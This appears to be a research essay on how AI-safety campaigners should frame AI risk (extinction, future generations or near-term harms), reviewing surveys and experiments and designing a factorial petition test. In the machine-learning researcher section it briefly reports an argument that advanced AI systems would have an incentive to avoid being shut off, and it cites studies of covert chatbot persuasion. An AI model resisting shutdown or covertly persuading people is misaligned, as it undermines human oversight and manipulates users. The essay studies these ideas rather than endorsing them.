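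The forum post cites Britain's Online Safety Act as a hopeful precedent. After the British teenager Molly Russell died, her father campaigned about the harmful material Instagram had shown her. Parliament later passed the Act, which covers much more than one platform or kind of content, and ministers have kept extending it. The post concedes that the step from such laws to controls on the most advanced AI is the least proven part of its argument. Many people fighting data centres are angry about their electricity and water bills, and a company can satisfy them by building somewhere else.

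Counting signatures on different petitions would therefore be a poor way to compare framings. Suppose 10% of readers sign a petition for limits on chatbots after reading about children, and 5% sign one for testing advanced AI after reading about extinction. A campaigner who mainly wants testing may prefer the second message, even though the first got twice as many signatures. If Social Change Lab offered everyone the same petition for AI regulation, it avoided this problem, but people who sign such a petition may still disagree about which rules they want.

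### A few committed people

Defenders of extinction messages can reply that average results don't show how a message affects the few people who do most of a campaign's work or the few who change career.

Petition and MaxDiff tests can miss a message's ability to move a few people to do a lot. In a hypothetical test, a message about children and a message about extinction are each shown to 10,000 people. The children message leads 400 people to sign a petition, which takes them a minute each, or less than seven hours in total. The extinction message gets only 100 signatures, but five of those people go on to volunteer for three hours a week for 50 weeks, or 750 hours in total. Judged by signatures, the children message would be four times as effective. A MaxDiff test would also miss the difference in effort, because it records only which message a person finds most compelling. Someone who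 would give up every weekend to prevent extinction counts the same as someone who slightly prefers the extinction message to the other three on the screen.

Existing campaigners give the reply some support. Trippenbach and colleagues note that people in the AI safety community, themselves included, were moved to act by warnings of mortal danger. They take this as a sign that the community is unusual, and warn against expecting the same reaction from everyone else. But a campaign looking for more such people might conclude that it should use the same warnings. The forum post, which otherwise argues against leading with extinction, makes an exception for ControlAI, whose three-person team used the extinction argument to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians from different parties to publicly back AI safety measures. A hundred parliamentarians can do more about AI law than many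 thousands of petitioners, but they are too few to noticeably affect the results of a national survey.

ControlAI's success doesn't show that extinction was the best argument, since nobody tried a different one on a comparable group of parliamentarians. The personal meetings or the team's persistence might have mattered more. Publicly backing safety measures is also less risky for a politician than voting for a particular law against their party's wishes.

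Near-term harms also attract committed people. According to the forum post, more than 800 community groups in 49 American states are organising against data centres, and local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025. Running such a group takes far more effort than signing a petition. The reply therefore holds only if extinction messages are better than near-term ones at producing dedicated campaigners, and the examples of ControlAI and the data-centre groups cannot show that.

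Some audiences may also respond to reasons that fail with the public as a whole. The Seismic Foundation used its five-country survey to identify a group it calls World Guardians, who are fairly affluent, somewhat older and socially progressive, and who vote and sign petitions more than most. They are almost twice as likely as others to worry that AI will make life harder for future generations. Trippenbach and colleagues extrapolate from the survey that the group numbers 31.2 million, and they recommend approaching it with messages about everyday harms. A message about future generations might suit this group better than it would suit any other large audience, but nobody seems to have tried one.

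## What is known about recruiting researchers, students and officials

Recruiters need the few people who will change careers, start an organisation or sponsor a bill, and average results from surveys of the public can hide how those people respond to a message.

Suppose 1% of adults have the skills and freedom to take up AI safety work. A researcher gives 10,000 people a message about jobs and another 10,000 a message about extinction, and asks how interested they are on a scale from 1 to 7. The invented results are:

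| | Jobs message | Extinction message |
|---|---|---|
| Average interest, target 1% | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Average interest, other 99% | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Average interest, everyone | 4.99 | 4.52 |
| Share of target group applying for a training course | 2% | 10% |
| Applicants | 2 | 10 |

The jobs message scores almost half a point higher, but the extinction message attracts five times as many applicants. An ordinary survey of 1,000 people per message would miss this difference in applicants because it would include only about ten members of the target group for each message, of whom at most one could be expected to apply. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between application rates of 2% and 10%, the researcher would need about 135 members of the target group per message, or 270 in total. She could recruit them directly or survey about 27,000 members of the public to find them.

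The example shows only that researchers can't infer from the public's average response which message works better on likely recruits, so they have to study those recruits directly. It doesn't support extinction messages, because with other invented numbers the jobs message would do better in both groups.

### Machine-learning researchers

Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, nearly all of them chosen from people who had submitted papers to two large machine-learning conferences. Gates asked what they thought of two arguments: that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Each argument describes a danger, but neither mentions extinction or future generations. Participants were fairly evenly split on whether each argument was valid (Shermohammed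 and Gates, 2023, *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers*).

Of the 55 people who answered a question about working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, 13 (24%) were potentially interested. The interviewer was less likely to ask people who had rejected the arguments, to avoid frustrating them. If the 42 interviewees who did not answer the question had all said no, the share would have been 13%. Potential interest is also a weak commitment, since almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive.

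Five to six months after the interview, 51% said it had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had caused them to do something new at work. Few studies of AI messages follow people for that long. But the study had no control group, so some of these researchers might have done the same without the interview.

The reasons people gave for not being interested are more useful to a recruiter. Some had other research priorities or thought the problem wasn't theirs to solve. Others wanted to see examples of the risk in current systems. Many assumed companies, governments or society would deal with it. An appeal to future generations answers none of these objections. It might help with another objection, that the worst outcome wouldn't be very bad, but the people who raised it may have pictured something much milder than extinction.

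In a later pilot study, Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 machine-learning researchers to rate how much they liked and agreed with introductory readings and talks on AI safety, and how informative they found them. Jacob Steinhardt's series "More Is Different for AI" ranked first of eight, and Joe Carlsmith's talk "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" ranked last, just below an essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard. Common complaints were about philosophical approaches, speculation, and a focus on existential risks or fears. Participants wanted empirical evidence and wanted to hear from AI researchers.

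This is some of the most direct evidence that talk of existential risk can put specialists off, but the study was very small, and its materials differed in author, length and style as well as subject. Gates's own talk came second, and some participants may have been polite about it. As a commenter pointed out, the winning series spends little time on AI risk, so an article that never mentioned it might have won.

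Here too, averages can hide the preferences of a small group. If 13% to 24% of machine-learning researchers might consider alignment work, a sample of 28 would include about four to seven of them. Carlsmith's talk could have been the best of the eight for those few and still have come last overall. Gates and Burns note that effective altruists tend to like the three lowest-ranked items, including Carlsmith's. Perhaps these materials appeal to the unusual people who take up the cause, or perhaps people come to like them after joining.

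A much larger University College London survey asked more than 4,000 AI researchers the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI* that 3.4% of the 3,718 answers analysed mentioned existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use and 8.8% for misinformation. Another common theme, at 4.0%, was whether people can align and control AI.

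Karanam presents the result as a corrective to headlines about extinction. It suggests that the audience for a conference talk about extinction would be more concerned with other things. For a recruiter, though, the 3.4% who raised the subject unprompted are about 126 people, roughly the size of a cohort at MATS, an AI safety research fellowship. The survey had no question about whether any of them would consider changing what they work on.

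### Members of the effective altruism movement

Longtermism has much more support inside effective altruism than outside it. *EA Survey* (Jamie E and Moss, 2024) reports the views of about 3,000 people connected with the movement in late 2022. In the survey, 46% agreed with strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter more than anything else in doing good, and 37% disagreed. Answers clustered towards the two ends of the scale, so the movement contains one group that accepts this view and another that rejects it.

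AI risk and global poverty were the highest-rated causes. Respondents who agreed more with four ideas tended to prefer causes labeled longtermist in the survey, including AI, over those labeled near-termist. The four ideas were the importance of the long-term future, comfort with low-probability bets, neutrality about risk, and the belief that most future value lies in digital minds. The correlation was .55, so together they explain about 30% of the variation in that preference. Much of the support for longtermist causes must therefore have other sources, possibly including fear for people now alive.

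A supplementary survey a year later asked about 600 people how they had become involved. Most said that the movement's ideas had influenced them more than its specific causes. About 57% thought they probably would have joined even if the movement hadn't been working on the causes that interested them most, and 31.5% thought they probably wouldn't have. A pitch about abstract principles without a specific cause might have failed with the second group. The answers don't show whether people who joined because of AI had heard about extinction or about future generations.

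People who are more involved also lean further towards longtermist causes. Among the highly engaged, 47% gave their top rating only to a longtermist cause and 13% only to a near-termist one. Among the less engaged, the figures were 26% and 31%. Either people who favour longtermist causes are more likely to stay and become active, or becoming active changes people's priorities. Only the first explanation would be a reason for recruiters to lead with longtermism.

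Another survey seemed to show that committed effective altruists were unenthusiastic about the movement's shift towards longtermist causes. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that, of about 250 people who spent more than five hours a week on one of the movement's causes, about 30% saw the shift as positive and 35% did not. A researcher from Rethink Priorities objected that the organisation's own sample included more than 500 employees of effective altruist organisations, who gave AI risk and biosecurity the highest priority.

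The two results can be reconciled despite the researchers' disagreement, because someone can rank AI risk first and still think the movement has neglected animals or global health. More surprisingly, participants predicted far more enthusiasm for longtermism from one another than they expressed themselves. If active members misjudge one another this badly, recruiters may also misjudge what motivates people.

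### Students and new entrants

There is little evidence on students. Kestin and Soares cite a 2024 survey in which about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about six points either way, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. A recruiter who relied on the national figure would have overestimated support at Harvard. However, the surveys took place a year apart and may have differed in other ways, and agreeing with a statement is very different from choosing a career.

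The Oxford students in Schubert's experiment were more likely than the British public to find extinction uniquely bad without being reminded about the future. Students may be fairly open to the longtermist reason for preventing extinction but doubt that AI will cause it, though two surveys at two unusual universities can't establish this. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned students to different framings of AI risk and counted who joined a group or applied for a course.

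Surveys of people entering the field mostly track their careers. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go* covers more than 600 current participants and alumni of nine fellowships, and its preliminary estimate is that around 80% of alumni still work in AI safety. *Where do MATS alumni go* draws on a 2025 survey in which 123 former fellows described their jobs, funding and publications. Alumni chose whether to respond, and successful alumni were more likely to. Neither data set covers which argument first interested people in the field.

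In a comment under *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, the organisers of Alignment Jams, a series of research events, said they had asked 70 people about arguments for AI risk, or "basically, 'what converted you'". They offered to share the results privately. No survey of new entrants published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have included this question.

### Problems with asking people why they joined

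Even a large survey of entrants would leave out everyone who heard the message and didn't join. For example, student groups might give 9,000 people a talk about extinction and recruit 90 of them, then give 1,000 people a talk about future generations and recruit 20. A survey of the 110 recruits would find that 82% came through the extinction talk, though the talk about future generations was twice as effective per listener. The recruits couldn't correct this error, because they wouldn't know how many people heard each talk. They also couldn't say how many of the other 9,890 listeners lost interest and how many decided that AI safety was a cult.

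This survivorship bias also limits what recruiters can learn from Zabel's remark that she knew of few full-time workers drawn in by existential risk alone.

People also reconstruct their reasons for joining after the fact. Someone may go to a meeting because a friend invited her, stay because she likes the people, and read the arguments for longtermism a year later. If she then answers a survey about why she joined, the arguments are a more respectable answer than the friend. She may cite them and sincerely believe they were the reason. Personal contacts are among the most common ways people first hear of effective altruism, so this can't be rare. A friend's invitation also makes it hard to credit any framing with recruiting someone, because the friend might have succeeded with a different one.

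Questions about what might have happened are even harder to answer. The 31.5% who thought they probably wouldn't have joined without their favoured causes had to imagine a version of the movement that never existed, and some would perhaps have liked its other causes once they learned about them.

### Legislators

The best-controlled study of officials is *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024). In late 2021, the researchers worked with a think tank to send about 7,300 American state legislators one of six emails, chosen at random. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial-recognition error, or growing competition with China. Others offered expert information and a fact sheet. A control email gave only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Every email also invited the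 legislator to a real webinar on AI, and the researchers recorded who clicked, registered or attended.

Legislators who received a story engaged 30% more than the control group, and expert information worked about as well. The 30% is relative, so if 10% of the control group had engaged, 13% of those who received a story would have. Emails about social and ethical harms did as well as emails about the economy and international competition, among both Democrats and Republicans.

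Nobody asked the legislators for an opinion, so they had little reason to exaggerate their interest. But clicking on a story about a wrongful arrest shows curiosity, which is much weaker than a willingness to sponsor a bill. The experiment also took place before ChatGPT, and none of the messages that Schiff and Schiff describe concerned extinction or future generations. It shows that a near-term harm can interest legislators about as much as an economic message, but it doesn't show how a near-term harm compares with extinction.

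ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, has used the extinction framing with legislators, but without a comparison group. It asks British parliamentarians to sign a statement that begins by citing Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads on the risk of extinction. García Martínez, who leads this work, reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the first MPs and staffers who saw the statement warned, "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it." García Martínez kept the word. By 5 May 2026, 125 members of the British and devolved parliaments had signed, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*.

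The early advice was wrong, and a campaigner who followed it would never have found out. But it is unclear whether the word helped, because parliamentarians could have signed for other reasons. The statement also says that specialised AI boosts growth, that superintelligence would compromise national security, and that Britain should deliver the binding regulation it has promised. It does not mention future generations.

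About 48.5% of politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. This high rate excludes those who declined to meet, who may have been the ones the subject put off. The 125 signatures also weren't independent of each other. García Martínez describes slow progress up to about 40 or 50 supporters, after which colleagues made introductions and meetings became easier to get. At a rate of 48.5%, 160 first meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so many of the other supporters must have signed by email or before a meeting began.

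lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, on subjects such as climate and an EU referendum, and places it at or near the top for speed of recruitment. The comparison comes from members of a group that collaborates with ControlAI, which they disclose. It also compares whole campaigns, each with its own cause, staff and demands, so it can't isolate the effect of a framing.

Local US officials were becoming more receptive to AI regulation before ControlAI approached anyone. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 local elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. If opinion in Westminster moved similarly, a campaign with a different message might also have found many willing signatories. García Martínez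 herself credits the spread of deepfakes and the speed of AI development with part of the change.

About half of the officials surveyed by Hatz and colleagues (52%) felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Schiff and Schiff found more engagement among legislators in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. For many officials, having someone explain AI may matter more than which danger comes first. They also want to know what they can do. One parliamentarian interrupted a ControlAI briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" García Martínez now brings up practical steps earlier.

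### What recruits work on afterwards

A framing may affect both how many people join the field and what they do once there. Someone who joins because a chatbot harmed a teenager may build a career in child safety and never work on controlling advanced systems. Someone who joins out of concern about extinction has a reason to look for the work that most reduces that risk. Someone concerned about future generations might work on AI, but might equally choose to work on pandemics, or leave AI if another problem came to seem more important for the far future.

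If this is right, the number of recruits can be as misleading as an average rating. A message that brings in 20 people, four of whom end up working on extinction risks, adds fewer people to that work than one that brings in eight, six of whom do. The same concern applies to gentle introductions for machine-learning researchers, because readers may come away wanting to work on the topics covered there rather than on extinction risks.

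But after people join the field, they meet colleagues, hear new arguments and go where there are jobs, so within a few years the first message they heard may hardly matter. Nobody appears to have measured whether it has a lasting effect. A study would have to record the framing each person first encountered and what that person was working on years later, and the fellowship data cover only the later work.

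The closest evidence is indirect and comes from the survey by Jamie E and Moss. Respondents who agreed with the four ideas associated with longtermism tended to give priority to AI risk, but the link was much weaker for biosecurity and nuclear security. This is some evidence against the worry that longtermist recruits would spread out across every catastrophic risk. But the survey measured beliefs and priorities at the same time, and working on AI may have made some people more longtermist.

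Some politicians in contact with ControlAI have since acted in line with an extinction framing. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), Lord Fairfax of Cameron said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "the global priority", and thanked ControlAI for help with the speech. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill, which ControlAI drafted, to prevent the development of superintelligence. Bills of this kind very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

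ControlAI stayed in touch with its supporters, and García Martínez describes how conversations that began with the statement on binding regulation moved on to a prohibition. With that much contact, a politician who first became interested through deepfakes might also have ended up discussing a prohibition. García Martínez says deepfakes have already led some parliamentarians to look more deeply into AI.

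## Designing a test that could settle the question

No published experiment on AI messages appears to have varied only the reason given for caring about AI risk and then counted what people did. Political scientists have already tested campaign messages on hundreds of thousands of people, so such an experiment wouldn't require new methods. Suppose a researcher wants to know which framing gets the most British adults to sign a real petition for independent safety testing of advanced AI, and expects about 25% to sign.

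### Changing one thing at a time

The framings differ in who suffers, when and how badly. A factorial design varies each of these separately and tests every combination. The researcher could start from one template with a choice of words in three places:

> Companies are building AI systems that they cannot reliably control. Researchers disagree about the odds, but many fear that within [five / fifty] years such a system could kill [thousands of people / everyone on Earth]. Think about what that would mean for the people [you love today / born after us]. Please sign this petition for independent safety testing.

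The message varies in three places, with two options for each, which makes eight versions. All eight have the same number of words, cite the same unnamed researchers, are equally vague about the odds and make the same request. The combination of "five", "everyone on Earth" and "you love today" gives an extinction framing. Changing only the last phrase to "born after us" gives a future-generations framing. Nanda and MacAskill argued about this comparison without data.

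Equal length matters because a framing given a longer text may win for that reason alone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI that argued freely with one that had to reply at human speed and in about 50 words, instead of its usual 300 or so. The unrestricted AI moved opinions 4.2 percentage points further.

Even if every message states the same odds, readers may not find them equally believable, because thousands of deaths may be easier to imagine than everyone's. The researcher should therefore ask participants, after the petition, how likely they think the disaster is. If the extinction versions get fewer signatures and readers find them less believable, half of the messages in a follow-up experiment could explain how AI could kill people.

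Harms already under way don't fit the template, which describes everyone being killed, so testing them requires a ninth message. Its second sentence could be "Researchers disagree about the scale, but chatbots have already given dangerous advice to teenagers who were thinking about suicide." Comparing this message with the extinction versions would show a campaigner which to use, but not why it worked better, because the harm it describes is both smaller and more certain than extinction.

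### Many versions of each message

The researcher can't rely on their own instinct or a consultant's to find one sentence that represents each framing fairly. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, compared people's predictions with the measured effects of real campaign messages. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), 1,524 political professionals did barely better than chance across 172 messages on 21 issues. Laypeople did about as well, and professionals with more experience did no better than those with less. But in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, academics and practitioners predicted the effects of seven messages about masks more accurately than laypeople did, though every group overestimated the effects.

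Even good messages vary in how much they persuade. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which Democratic and other left-leaning American campaigns tested 617 video adverts on more than 500,000 people. The average advert moved voting intentions by 2.3 points in 2018, by 1.2 points in the less prominent races of 2020 and by 0.8 points in that year's presidential race. The standard deviation of the adverts' true effects was roughly half the average effect.

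Suppose AI messages vary as much, raising signing by 3 points on average with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and suppose two framings are equally good. If the researcher writes three messages for each framing, as Trippenbach and colleagues did for each theme, chance differences between the messages alone will typically put the framings about 1.2 points apart, and sometimes 2.4. Recruiting more people won't shrink this gap, but with 20 messages per framing it will rarely reach 1 point.

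She could therefore write 20 templates, each with a different opening and a different account of the danger, and produce all eight versions of each. An unusually good template would help every framing equally. Argyle et al. (2025) suggest using language models to write variations of an argument in a consistent tone, style and format, which would make 160 texts practical to produce. Someone would still have to read all 160 to check that only the intended words changed.

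### Two control groups

One control group should see only the petition. Another should first read an unrelated text as long as the AI messages, perhaps about texting while driving, one of the subjects of the control videos in the campaign experiments. If the two groups sign equally often, reading something first makes no difference by itself, and the researcher can attribute any effect of the AI messages to their content.

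Whether a message looks successful can depend on what the control group sees. In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, a study from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, all four messages made people more willing to follow health guidance than no message did. But none consistently beat a standard public-health message, so a plain reminder may have been enough. In the AI study, the petition's description provides that reminder, and a framing has to improve on it.

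Dropout can also distort the comparison. In the 2018 adverts data, Hewitt and colleagues found that people who had watched the unrelated video were more likely to skip the questions that followed. A petition makes dropout easier to handle, because the researcher can count everyone who started the study and treat anyone who left as not having signed.

### One main outcome

The researcher should preregister one main outcome, preferably a petition signature rather than a rating. She should count only people who complete the form on the petition's own website, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in their petition experiments. The petition could ask for independent testing of AI systems, which is a fair request for all the framings because testing could catch both a chatbot that endangers teenagers and a system that might escape human control.

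If a study doesn't name its main outcome in advance, the same data can support quite different conclusions. *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* reports on 935 climate sceptics who read either one of 60 newspaper articles about climate change or a control article. Their belief that climate change is urgent rose by 0.23 standard deviations, while an index that gave equal weight to beliefs, policy support, actions and donations rose by only 0.07. Both figures are correct, but a researcher who could choose the main outcome after seeing the results might well report the larger one.

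A single petition can be unrepresentative too. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people to click a screen repeatedly to raise money for the organisation behind a petition, those who had talked to the persuasive AI clicked more. Much of the difference came from one petition, on child poverty, and without that petition the difference was not statistically significant. If the AI risk study gives a clear result, someone should repeat it with a different request, such as one for an international agreement.

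### How many people it takes

The number of people determines the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that the study would usually find. "Usually" conventionally means 80% of the time, which researchers call 80% power. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares who sign in two groups, the number needed in each group is approximately

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

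The 7.85 comes from 80% power and the usual 5% significance threshold. For 25% and 28%, the sum in square brackets is 0.1875 + 0.2016 = 0.3891. Dividing by 0.03² and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 3,400 people per group.

| Signing in the two groups | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 25% and 33% | 500 |
| 25% and 30% | 1,250 |
| 25% and 28% | 3,400 |
| 25% and 27% | 7,500 |
| 25% and 26% | 30,000 |

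Halving the difference a trial is meant to detect roughly quadruples the number of people it needs, because the difference is squared in the calculation. With about 430 people in each of its eight planned conditions, Social Change Lab's trial would usually detect only differences of about 8 points or more. Few framings are likely to differ by that much. Even the best and worst of the eight strategies that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in seven-minute conversations were only 7.5 points apart.

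A factorial design makes better use of participants. With 850 people for each of the eight messages, 3,400 read that everyone could die and 3,400 read that thousands could. The same 6,800 people are also split evenly between messages about five years and fifty years, and between messages about loved ones and later generations. The researcher can make three comparisons, each able to detect a difference of 3 points, with the number of people needed for one.

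The comparison between extinction messages that mention future generations and those that don't is less sensitive, because it uses only the four messages in which everyone dies. That leaves 1,700 people on each side, enough to detect a difference of about 4 points. If this is the main question, she should double the number of people who read the eight messages.

Three more groups of 3,400 people, who would see the message about teenagers, the unrelated text or only the petition, bring the basic study to 17,000 people. It would cost $42,500 at $2.50 per person, the figure campaign practitioners gave Hewitt and colleagues for testing adverts. A study with real signatures and a follow-up would cost more, but it would still be cheap for a movement that has argued about the question since 2022. The researcher should also name one main comparison in advance. If she wants to treat four as equally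 important, a strict correction for multiple tests raises the number of people needed by about 40%.

### Different audiences and different years

An average can hide opposite reactions. Suppose the phrase "everyone on Earth" raises signing by 3 points among liberals and lowers it by 3 points among conservatives. If the two groups are equally large, the average effect is zero, and a researcher who looked only at that figure would conclude that the wording makes no difference. Statisticians call it an interaction between audience and message when a message's effect depends on who reads it.

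A study of 6,800 people, half liberal and half conservative, would usually detect this reversal, because the two effects are 6 points apart. If the wording instead adds 3 points among liberals and nothing among conservatives, the gap is only 3 points and the study needs four times as many people, or about 27,000. The comparison needs so many people because each effect is estimated from only half of them, and the random errors in the two estimates add up.

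Researchers often test for interactions in studies far too small to detect them, and if they check enough subgroups, one will seem to respond differently by chance. A comparison of liberals and conservatives is worth preregistering because their views on extinction have moved so far apart since 2023. Results for other subgroups can provide ideas for later studies.

The best message may also change from year to year. Hewitt and colleagues checked whether features such as a negative tone, new facts or an appeal to anger predicted which adverts worked. In 39 checks for consistency across elections, only one feature passed. In both sets of 2020 races, "pushier" adverts did more to improve opinions of the candidate, but not voting intentions.

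Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed tests of policy adverts that other researchers had repeated after six months, and found that the adverts that did better the first time tended to do better again. A campaign could therefore reasonably rely on a good result for some months. But a result from before a major AI incident or an election may not hold afterwards, and a campaign still using a 2023 test in 2026 should run it again.

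### What remains after a few weeks

Most framing studies measure opinions within minutes, and the effects often shrink soon afterwards. When Tappin and Hewitt told Americans where the parties stood on policy issues, about half of the effect on people's own opinions remained three days later (*Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a panel survey experiment*). Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) asked people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). This moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained after three weeks. The pessimistic message about jobs that Battiston and colleagues tested had no detectable effect after two months.

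*The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* suggests that such declines may occur because people forget what they read or because demand effects inflated their first answers. A second survey that seems unrelated to the first removes much of the pressure to please the researchers. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) describes such a survey, conducted at least four weeks later. Of the original participants, 82% took part, and there was no evidence that the people who dropped out differed between the groups.

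People can't sign the same petition twice, so the AI follow-up should offer a new action, such as emailing their MP about safety testing. If 82% of participants return, the researcher must start with about 4,150 people per group to have 3,400 left. That is enough only if the effect hasn't faded. If a 3-point difference has halved, detecting it against the same 25% baseline takes about 13,300 people per group. If a smaller study finds nothing after a month, the researcher can't tell whether the effect has disappeared or only halved.

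### Opponents and people who scroll past

Campaigns also face opponents, and a message that works on its own may stop working once people hear a reply. *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* reports an experiment with 2,167 people in which a message about the scientific consensus raised estimates of that consensus by about 20 points. The gain disappeared when people also read a claim that there was no consensus.

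The researcher should test two rival messages, because some replies hurt one framing more than others. "Extinction by AI is science fiction" counters only the extinction versions, while "Testing will slow British companies and do nothing about China" applies to the petition under any framing. The second kind of reply can be powerful. *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies*, a review of many experiments, found that evidence that a policy doesn't work lowers support about as much as evidence that it works raises it.

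The test should also vary the timing of the reply, with some participants seeing it immediately and others only in the second survey. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) criticise framing research for concentrating on a single moment, when real debates go on for months. *Dynamic Public Opinion* (Chong and Druckman, 2010), which they cite, found that people who receive competing messages at different times tend to give more weight to the later one, because the earlier arguments have faded.

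People in experiments also read messages because someone pays them to, which may be the largest difference from real life. Velez and colleagues gave some people a chatbot that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, 40% of them had never encountered an argument about it, and attitudes in the whole group had moved by 0.03 standard deviations. Other participants were assigned a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them, which moved their attitudes by 0.36. Lack of exposure doesn't explain the whole gap, because the first chatbot also mentioned the subject only in passing.

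To measure this, the researcher could show some participants only a headline among several others and let them choose what to open. Suppose 40% open the extinction message and it raises signing among them by 3 percentage points, while 10% open the message about teenagers and it raises signing among them by 6 points. Across everyone who saw the headlines, the extinction message adds 1.2 points and the message about teenagers adds 0.6, even though it has twice the effect on those who open it. The comparison has to include everyone who saw each headline, because readers choose what to open.

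Detecting a difference of 0.6 points would take more than 80,000 people per group, so this part of the study should run on social media, where Extinction Rebellion's trial reached 350,000 people. The platform would have to choose at random which advert each person sees, instead of showing each advert to the people judged likely to click on it.

Even then, nobody should expect the effect sizes in the survey to carry over to a campaign. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* gives a conversion factor of about 100 for the American adverts, so an advert that moved voting intentions by 1.5 points in a survey would move real votes by about 0.015 points. People may be easier to persuade about AI because it is a newer subject than a presidential candidate, but the survey is still more useful for ranking messages than for forecasting signatures. The ranking also depends on all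 the effects shrinking by the same proportion outside the survey, an assumption that Hewitt and colleagues say nobody has tested.

### Testing only what advocates believe

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge descriptions of contact from political campaigns. People found openly persuasive contact less acceptable than contact meant to inform, and it damaged their trust in the organisation more. Because a campaign can lose trust even as it wins signatures, the second survey in the AI study should ask how much people trust the organisation behind the petition.

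For its own work, Rethink Priorities rules out responding to such a finding by hiding what the organisation wants, however tempting that is. It says that advocates should not shape their outreach just to suit what people like and "disguise their true beliefs", and that testing should help them explain their principles in a way people can understand.

The campaigners should read all the messages before the study starts and remove any they don't believe. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away shouldn't test "within five years", because that version will be much harder to give up once it has won. The message about teenagers is honest if the organisation also cares about teenagers and is open about its other aims. But Lifland's objection applies if it cares only about extinction and uses teenagers to get signatures.

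The researcher can check whether a message misleads people by asking those who signed what they think the organisation is trying to achieve. If most signers who read the message about teenagers say "make chatbots safe for children", and the organisation mainly wants to stop companies from building superintelligence, the message has misled them, however many signatures it collected.
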